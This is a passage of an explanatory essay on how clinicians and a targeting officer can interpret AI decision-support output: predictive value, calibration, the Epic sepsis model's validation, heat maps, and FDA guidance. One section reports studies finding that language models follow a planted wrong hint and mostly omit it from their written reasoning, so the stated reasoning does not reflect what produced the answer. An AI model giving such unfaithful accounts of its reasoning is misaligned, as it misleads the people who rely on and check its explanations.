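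If 1 per cent of 10,000 patients have a tumour, the software marks 90 of the 100 tumours. It also marks 5 per cent of the 9,900 healthy scans, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 boxes, about 15 per cent, are correct. At a clinic for patients with suspicious symptoms, perhaps 20 per cent have a tumour. There the same software marks 1,800 of 2,000 tumours and 400 of 8,000 healthy scans, so about 82 per cent of the boxes are correct. The general formula is:

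positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

People often confuse a test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, with its predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86 per cent of patients with prostate cancer. This figure is the test's sensitivity, so a man with a positive result cannot conclude from it that he almost certainly has cancer.

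A hypothetical target-recognition tool has the same sensitivity and specificity. Its maker tests it on 500 weapons stores and 500 other buildings. It classifies 925 of the 1,000 correctly, so the maker can truthfully advertise 92.5 per cent accuracy. Of the 475 buildings it nominates as weapons stores, 450 are. An army then runs the tool over a city of 20,000 buildings, of which 100 are weapons stores. The tool finds 90 of them but also nominates 995 other buildings, so only about one nomination in twelve is correct. The software works exactly as it did in the test, but a smaller share of its nominations are correct because only one building in 200 in the city is a weapons store, compared with half of those in the test.

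A commander who relied on the test would expect about one in twenty nominations to be wrong. But if he struck every building on the list, eleven in twelve strikes would hit the wrong building.

The tool could still be useful. Suppose analysts use it only on 200 buildings that informants have already reported, and 80 of these are weapons stores. It would then nominate 72 weapons stores and 6 other buildings, so 92 per cent of its nominations would be correct. That figure holds only if the tool adds evidence of its own. If it already uses the informants' reports as data, the analysts are counting the same reports twice.

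### Whether 0.83 means 83 per cent

A score of 0.83 means an 83 per cent chance only if the software is well calibrated, so that its scores match how often its predictions later prove correct. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) repeats a description of calibration as the "Achilles heel of predictive analytics", because poor calibration leads doctors to treat too many patients or too few.

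A system can rank cases very well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score would leave the most suspicious building at the top of the list, but a score of 0.83 would become 0.415.

Good calibration in one place may not carry over to another. Suppose the maker calibrated the officer's software on the test with equal numbers of weapons stores and other buildings. A score of 0.83 there means odds of about 5 to 1 that the building is a weapons store. In the city, the odds before anyone runs the software are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of about 5 to 199, or 2.4 per cent. (This assumes that weapons stores and other buildings each get the same spread of scores in both places.)

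A hospital can correct for this because it can count how many of its patients turned out to have tumours, but nobody has counted the weapons stores in an enemy city, so the officer's starting figure is a guess. Doctors also must judge how likely a particular patient is to have a disease before testing for it, and *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses the controversy over how subjective that judgment is.

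### No failures in 300 trials

A supplier may report that its software made no mistakes in testing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the rule of three, which applies to such results. If something has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. For 300 trials, this limit is 1 per cent, because software with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

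The supplier would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show in this way that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

The rule gives an upper limit, which is usually much higher than the most likely rate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, or about one failure in 750 for 300 trials, and argue that it is fairer when comparing two procedures. An army choosing between two suppliers might reasonably use this estimate, but an officer who wants to know how bad the software could be needs the upper limit.

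Both calculations require independent trials, which battlefield tests rarely provide. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 pictures of each of 10 buildings on a training range. Software that recognises a building in one picture will probably recognise it in the other 29, so the test provides closer to 10 independent trials than 300. With 10 trials and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

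The trials are also unlikely to be representative. On a training range, soldiers play the enemy and few civilians are present. A real enemy looks for disguises that fool the software and uses the successful ones everywhere, so failures come in clusters. Hospitals can get a representative sample more easily because they can run the software on every patient who arrives over several months and later find out who was ill. Even then, repeated scans of one patient are not independent trials.

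A small error rate also makes at least one mistake likely in a long list. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes software that inspects an object in up to 30 separate images and judges 95 per cent of them correctly. For an object with 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The same would be true of a day's list of 30 targets if each had a 95 per cent chance of being correct. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, more lists will be free of mistakes, but a list that does contain mistakes may contain many.

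### Changed conditions and wrong data

Stadelmann and colleagues explain that developers who rely on a test result assume future cases will resemble the training data. This assumption fails under distribution shift.

When only the prevalence changes, as it does between the tool's test and the city, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the formula gives the new predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, though it notes that they can vary in practice.

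The formula does not help if the cases look different from those in the test. A hospital might buy a sharper scanner, on which old scars show the ragged edges that used to suggest a tumour. The software would then mark more scars, and its specificity would be lower than the figure in the test record. The same sign can also come to mean something else, as frequent changes of address did in Gaza once the war had displaced most people there. If such changes are gradual, performance drifts and the test becomes less relevant over time.

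A learning system computes a score for any input, however unlike its training data, so users can't tell from the score alone whether an input is unfamiliar. Methods for detecting such inputs exist, but Stadelmann and colleagues note that current systems often lack them.

An average can also hide poor performance in a particular group. Suppose software correctly clears 950 of 1,000 healthy patients, a specificity of 95 per cent. If 100 of these patients have old tuberculosis scars, the software might clear only 77 of them and 873 of the other 900. A hospital that treats many patients with such scars would get far more false alarms than the average suggests, even if the software performed as well on each group as it did in the test.

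In all these cases the model gives a wrong output for correct data. The officer's problem may have been different, because his latest picture was two days old. Running the software again with a new picture that shows the families' laundry and children can identify the cause. The old data caused the error if the score drops sharply, and the model caused it if the score stays at 0.83. A hospital can make the same comparison after its software analyses the wrong patient's scan.

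A test with fresh, correct data measures only the model's errors, so a perfect test record doesn't rule out a mistake caused by an old picture. Better software may not help either when the intelligence is out of date, as it reportedly was before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An officer using the model is more likely to catch this kind of error than a flaw in the model itself, because he can check a picture's date but can't spot a flaw among millions of numbers.

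### The Epic sepsis model

A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, is a well-documented example of the difference between a developer's test and later experience. The tool, released in 2018, calculates a risk score for every hospital patient every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and tested it on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

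Epic gave its results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's reported range as 0.76 to 0.83.

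Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those who developed sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

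In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Epic and the researchers had tested the model against different definitions of sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another problem, found in a later Michigan study of about 77,000 adults. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model relied on data such as tests and treatments, which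 doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. A doctor who took a high score as a second opinion might therefore have been relying on a score that reflected her own suspicion.

Results also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues report that the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine hospitals, and was 0.65 when they combined the independent studies. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

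Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

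Most of its alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would have set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

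In August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. A doctor in one of those organisations can't use the second version's test results as reassurance about the first.

Two other evaluations show how much the measured performance of the second version depends on the researchers' choices. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran this version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing doctors the scores. They found that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 per cent risk. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it at three hospitals around Boston without adjusting it to local patients.

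| Study | What differed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | The health system | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Which of three definitions of sepsis the researchers used | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Whether the patient was in intensive care, on a ward or in the emergency department | 0.76, 0.82 or 0.90 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Whether the researchers used each patient's highest score or scores from throughout the stay | 0.86 or 0.62 |

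The last row matters most to a doctor on duty. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one when they used each patient's highest score, but 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as a doctor would see them. Many hospitals silence repeated alarms for several hours, and when the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Adjusting the model to local patients would probably have improved these results. Wong and colleagues studied adjusted versions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they assessed individual predictions over the following four hours.

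### Which group does the case belong to?

An error rate describes a group, and because each patient belongs to many groups, it can be unclear which group's rate to use for a particular patient. This is called the reference-class problem. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the probability of disease after a positive result can depend on the patient's sex or whether he smokes.

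Suppose the radiologist's software is well calibrated overall, so that 83 of every 100 spots with a score of 0.83 are tumours. Suppose also that 20 of those 100 spots are in patients with old tuberculosis scars, and that only 8 of the 20 are tumours, compared with 75 of the other 80. If her patient has such scars, a score of 0.83 means a 40 per cent chance of a tumour instead of 83 per cent.

The sepsis model's results in Boston differed by age. Among patients under 34, it caught 35 per cent of cases, and 23 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67 per cent of cases, but only 14 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. An alarm was more likely to be correct for a young patient than for an older one, but the model missed most young patients who developed sepsis. Specificity was 99 per cent in the younger group and 68 per cent in the older one, so it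 should not be assumed to be stable across age groups.

A doctor with a 30-year-old patient in intensive care might want figures for young patients in intensive care. But the whole group under 34 included only 54 cases of sepsis, of which the model caught 19. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 49 per cent, and the estimate for a narrower group would be even less precise. If the doctor kept adding details, the group would eventually contain only her patient, and she would have no error rate to use.

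The officer has the same difficulty. Suppose 90 per cent of the tool's nominations were correct in the whole test, 70 per cent in crowded districts, and 40 per cent when the picture was more than a day old. The nominated building is in a crowded district, and his picture of it is two days old. All three figures are accurate, and he can't determine from statistics alone which one to use.

A sensible approach is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases, defined by features with a known reason to affect the errors. The age of a picture is such a feature, because people move, whereas the colour of the roof probably isn't. A few small groups will do badly by chance, so a cautious officer could always find one with terrible results and reject every nomination. The testers can prevent this misuse of the figures by choosing the important features before they see the results. If the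 officer then prefers the 90 per cent figure to the 40 per cent one, he should be able to say why the age of the picture doesn't matter for this building.

### What the user still has to check

A good record lets the radiologist conclude, for example, that in patients similar to hers, at her hospital's threshold, about 15 of every 100 boxes contained a tumour. She can use this as a starting probability to judge how much more evidence she needs before she recommends a needle biopsy. She cannot conclude from the record that this spot is a tumour.

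She still has to check that the software analysed the right scan and that her patient resembles the people the software was tested on. She also needs evidence about the spot beyond what the software used. An earlier scan is often the most useful, because a spot that has not changed for years is much less likely to be cancer than one that has doubled in size.

The officer needs the same kind of evidence, and probably more of it than he expects. In the city of 20,000 buildings, the tool flagged 90 weapons stores and 995 other buildings as weapons stores. If a second source with the same sensitivity and specificity checked all of these, it would confirm 81 of the weapons stores and about 50 of the other buildings, so 38 per cent of the targets supported by both sources would still be wrong. A third source of the same quality would reduce that share to about 3 per cent.

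These figures hold only if the sources make their mistakes independently. An analyst who studies the same two-day-old picture would miss the two families for the same reason the software did, so she does not count as a second source on who is in the building. A new drone flight would count, and a call to a neighbor might.

The test record can't replace the verification that Article 57 requires, because it would be the same whether or not families had moved into this building. A new drone picture can reveal that they have, though informants and drone pictures also have error rates, so no check gives certainty.

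## How far a human can understand the basis of a recommendation

The radiologist might accept or reject a score of 0.83 with more confidence if she understood why the software produced it. Understanding why could mean knowing how the software computes a score from the millions of numbers in its file, which parts of this scan raised the score, or when the software is usually right. She can learn the last of these from a good test record, even if nobody can explain how the software computes its scores.

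People easily mistake one kind of understanding for another. When a hospital asks how its software works, the vendor may show a scan with the suspicious spot coloured red. At best, the radiologist can see from the picture which part of the scan influenced the result. She can't learn from it how the software computed that result or how often it is wrong about such spots.

### Why nobody can follow the computation

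Doctors can follow a short scoring rule. One common rule for pneumonia gives a patient one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A doctor can add up the score in her head, and if she thinks the patient seems confused only because he is deaf, she can subtract that point.

Training adjusts the numbers in a large learned model only to make its scores more accurate, so the intermediate results of its calculations need not match any idea that doctors use. Researchers have worked out what some parts of large networks respond to, but they cannot yet fully explain a single score to a clinician.

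People may be unable to understand a model because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term "black box" for both cases. A hospital can negotiate with a vendor for access to a secret model, but a model that is too complicated to understand remains so even if the vendor discloses all of it.

### What heat maps and feature attributions show

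Developers offer post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output. For a scan, the explanation is usually a saliency map, or heat map. A typical method estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's score, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. For other data, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs.

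SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a calculation from game theory. Suppose the officer's software would give the building a score of 0.20 without phone data or vehicle movements, 0.50 with the phone data alone, 0.40 with the vehicle movements alone, and 0.83 with both. The phone data raises the score by 0.30 if the method adds it first and by 0.43 if it adds it second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.365. The vehicle movements get the average of 0.20 and 0.33, which is 0.265. The two shares add up to 0.63, the difference between 0.20 and 0.83.

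The sums are exact, but they depend on what replaces the phone data when it is left out. The software needs some value for that input, so the method uses data from other buildings, and a different choice of buildings would give different shares. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that such methods identify the most influential inputs but not what the model has learned about them. The officer would know that the phone data counted for more than the vehicles, but not whether the software had detected the phones of known fighters or had only learned that weapons stores in an earlier war stood on busy streets.

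An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. A heat map can be plausible without being faithful. In a made-up example, a hospital sends patients with suspected cancer to its newest scanner, which leaves a faint grain across the whole picture, and software trained there learns that grainy scans often contain tumours. For the radiologist's patient, the software starts from a score of 0.13, adds 0.20 for the spot and 0.50 for the grain, and reports 0.83. The spot covers 400 pixels, so each contributes 0.0005. The grain covers a million pixels, so each contributes only 0.0000005. If the heat map colours each pixel by its own contribution, the spot looks a thousand times brighter than the rest of the scan, even though the grain raised the score more.

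The radiologist sees the software's colour highlighting where she would have looked herself and concludes that the spot accounts for the score, although most of it came from grain the scanner introduced into the image. To discover this, someone would have to change the scan and run the software again. The score would still be 0.63 with healthy tissue pasted over the spot, but would fall to 0.33 with the grain removed.

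Real imaging models have similar weaknesses. *Mask of Truth* warns that they can rely on irrelevant parts of an image or on shortcuts in the training data, and so perform better in development than on data from elsewhere.

Explanations can help developers find such faults, because developers can compare many cases and have time to experiment. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and gave great weight to whether a priest had visited the patient. Presumably the priest often came because staff or relatives already expected a death. A developer who notices this can remove the variable before any hospital uses the model. A doctor looking at one patient's score is much less likely to notice such a pattern.

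### A trial of heat maps with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

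Participants first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

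| | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even at the top of that range clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without any AI. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

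The researchers made the model's faults easy to see. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes heat maps that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. Perhaps many did not know how to read a heat map. They were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey instead of treating patients, so experienced radiologists might do better.

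The result puts a clinician in an awkward legal position. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis and the hospital keeps the heat map, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that it highlighted the bones. The heat map would then make her look more careless, even though it hadn't helped her decide.

### Explanations and source citations in later trials

Experiments since then have mostly found that explanations change how people feel about advice more than how well they judge it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who checked claims with an AI system rated its explanations helpful, but they relied on wrong advice about as often as participants who got no explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the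 software presented its advice, but did not help participants tell right advice from wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured participants' accuracy after they saw a prediction and again after they saw the explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, but the heat map added no statistically significant gain.

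| Study | What it measured | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | How often people overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Accuracy when the AI was right | 64.8% | 62.0% |
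| Neurosurgeons in the review | Accuracy on brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Averages can hide differences between users. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who disagreed with a wrong suggestion switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time when it came with a text explanation. Among people with AI experience, the rate was 36.9 per cent with text and 59.0 per cent with bar charts. Medical expertise may matter too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites an experiment on skin diagnoses in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

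A citation seems more useful than a heat map because a doctor can read the source herself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the software's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

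When physicians had been right and the software was wrong, those who found no supporting citation kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation supported the software kept it in only 8 of 23. A cited passage could discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the claim. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her answer.

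It was reasonable for the physicians to be impressed by a supporting citation. Among the decisions where they saw a citation and only one side had initially been right, the software was right in 121 and the physician in 23, so siding with the software was usually the better choice. But that also means that reading the citations did little to catch the software's remaining errors, which a hospital would want a second reader to catch.

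### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

The software in that trial used a language model, a learning system that produces text piece by piece. Such a model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This looks more promising than a heat map because the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model may also have been heading for its answer from the start and produced reasoning that fits it.

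Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They blanked out one reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. This changed the answer for only about 10 per cent of the steps. The result suggests that the answers may not depend much on the stated reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a doctor with four good reasons for a diagnosis would also keep it after losing one.

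In one test, researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half. A doctor who includes her own guess in the question might therefore get it back with new reasons and mistake this for a second opinion.

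In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited multiple-choice medical questions. One asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide and explained why. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness. The model explained acute mountain sickness again and chose the same drug. That drug may still have been the best of the four options, but the model's explanation was about the wrong illness.

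Across all the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9 per cent of such edits left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the reasoning. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5 per cent, so keeping the answer was rarely a mistake. The 72.9 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, because a sensible doctor might also not mention a change that makes no difference. It also comes from small open models, whose rates ranged from 26 to 96 per cent, so it is an unreliable guide to the largest commercial ones.

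A correct answer does not show that its explanation is faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found, on 150 exam questions, that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. An expert who judges the reasoning correct and complete has not established that it produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that establishing this requires researchers to change something and see whether the answer changes too. Researchers disagree about what such tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper with the opposite thesis, that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint.

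A doctor can use a model's written reasoning as a list of claims to verify without resolving the dispute over whether those claims produced the recommendation. If the model writes that the patient's potassium is dangerously high, she can look up the result. If it cites a guideline, she can check whether the guideline covers this patient.

### The four criteria and the FDA's 2026 guidance

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, an American law, decision-support software falls outside the definition of a medical device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

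1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

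The radiologist's software analyses a scan, so it is a device no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from a patient's record, such as software that suggests drugs.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, with enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the data they used represents her patients. The output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and warn of missing or unexpected data.

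The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers explain an algorithm's "logic or methods". According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), this now appears to be only one option, and describing the general approach may be enough. A developer could therefore say that the software uses machine learning, provided that the rest of the information lets a doctor understand the basis of the recommendation.

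The guidance also says that automation bias may keep a doctor from reviewing a recommendation even when she has the information to do so. She may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The FDA reasons that urgency makes both errors more likely, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against comparable software that predicts longer-term risk.

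Lawyers have criticised this part of the guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Better evidence of automation bias now exists, including the Jabbour trial, but that trial did not compare hurried clinicians with unhurried ones.

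The targeting officer has twenty minutes to decide, and the FDA worries about users under this kind of time pressure. When the user of medical software has no time to review its advice, the agency oversees the software. No outside regulator oversees the officer's software, and lawyers dispute whether it needs even the army's own weapons review.

### Whether seeing the inputs and test results counts as review

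A doctor may know what data the software used and how it performed in testing, but not how it turned one patient's data into a recommendation. One of the FDA's examples suggests that this knowledge is not quite enough. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which data it used, whether the developers tested it on independent cases, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

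The FDA does not insist on seeing the computation, but it does expect some explanation of the reasons for the individual recommendation. The developer of a complex model would probably use feature attribution to identify the key variables. In its labelling recommendations, the FDA does not ask for proof that the resulting list of variables is faithful to the model, so a plausible but misleading list might pass.

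The key variables can still reveal an error that nothing else on the screen would. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the training data, because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care.

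A doctor who checked this model's inputs would have found them correct. Her patient would have resembled the patients in the test, and a test on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the false pattern. But if the screen had shown that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk, she would probably have objected at once. Without that information, she has reviewed the reasons to give the software some weight in general, but not the basis of its recommendation for this patient.

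### Proven accuracy or a readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the problem by building models that people can understand from the start. A readable model for pneumonia would list asthma with a negative number of points, so the doctor would not need a separate method to guess at its effect. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box and criticizes most developers for never trying to build anything else.

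In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London argues that proven accuracy can justify relying on an unexplained system, particularly since medical theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be false. Doctors already rely on evidence that a drug helps without knowing why it does. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the way lithium steadies mood is still unclear.

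London has a good reply to the apparent counterexample of the asthma model. The model's developers had shown that it could predict deaths among patients who received the usual care, but not that patients did better when doctors used it to decide whom to admit. A trial comparing hospitals with and without the model could have exposed the danger, even if nobody had known about the asthma pattern. A hospital therefore can't rely on his argument if it has only a developer's test on old records, because the argument requires evidence from the model's actual use.

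In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues agreed with part of each position. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, they argued that common explanation methods may not help with individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. The later trials mostly support them on heat maps and text explanations, but provide less evidence about Rudin's proposal, because a model that is readable from the start needs no post-hoc explanation.

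Her proposal to use readable models instead of black boxes is most convincing when the inputs already mean something to a doctor, like age or blood pressure, and harder to apply to the pixels of a lung scan. Suppose a black box finds 90 of 100 tumours and a readable model finds 85. The readable model would be the better choice only if doctors who could see its reasons caught more than five extra tumours, or avoided enough needless biopsies to make up for the additional missed tumours. A hospital would have to measure this, because busy doctors may not notice when a model's reasons are wrong, even if they can read them.

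### The drug analogy in war

London's argument depends on trials having been run, and an army can't lawfully run an equivalent one. Its commanders would have to strike a random selection of the nominated buildings, then inspect all of them to see which had held weapons. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who consent and may benefit, the families in those buildings would have no say and could only be harmed.

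Bacteria are also more predictable than a military enemy. They become resistant to antibiotics, but laboratories can track the change and warn doctors, whereas an enemy who has found a way to fool the software will try to keep it secret.

An army can get some evidence of the software's accuracy without striking anything, by running it before troops search a district and comparing the buildings it nominates with what the troops find. If 150 of 200 nominated buildings contained weapons, the estimated share of correct nominations would be 75 per cent, give or take about six points. That estimate would be useful, but commanders often order air strikes where troops can't go, and the enemy may behave differently there.

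When a proper trial would be unethical, the FDA may approve a treatment based on animal studies. This can apply to anthrax treatments, for example, because nobody can deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. One condition is that scientists understand reasonably well how the disease does its harm and how the product prevents it. Regulators require this understanding because they can't get the proof in people that made it unnecessary for aspirin. Nobody has tested the officer's software in a trial or can explain how it works, so it has neither kind of support.

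Targeting software can give analysts a lead to investigate, and its developers can make the evidence behind a nomination visible. If the software nominated a building with a score of 0.83, the officer reviewing it might see that lorries had stopped there on two nights, that one phone there had also been at a known weapons store, and that the latest picture was two days old. He still would not know how the software turned these facts into the score, but he could ask whose phone it was and request a new picture.

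## How often clinicians accept wrong recommendations

The officer can ask whose phone it was only if he looks at the evidence behind the nomination, and the radiologist can catch a wrong box only if she examines the scan herself. But people tend to check less carefully once software has given them an answer, which contributes to automation bias, or over-reliance on automated outputs.

Psychologists first studied automation bias among pilots. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

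### Errors of commission and omission

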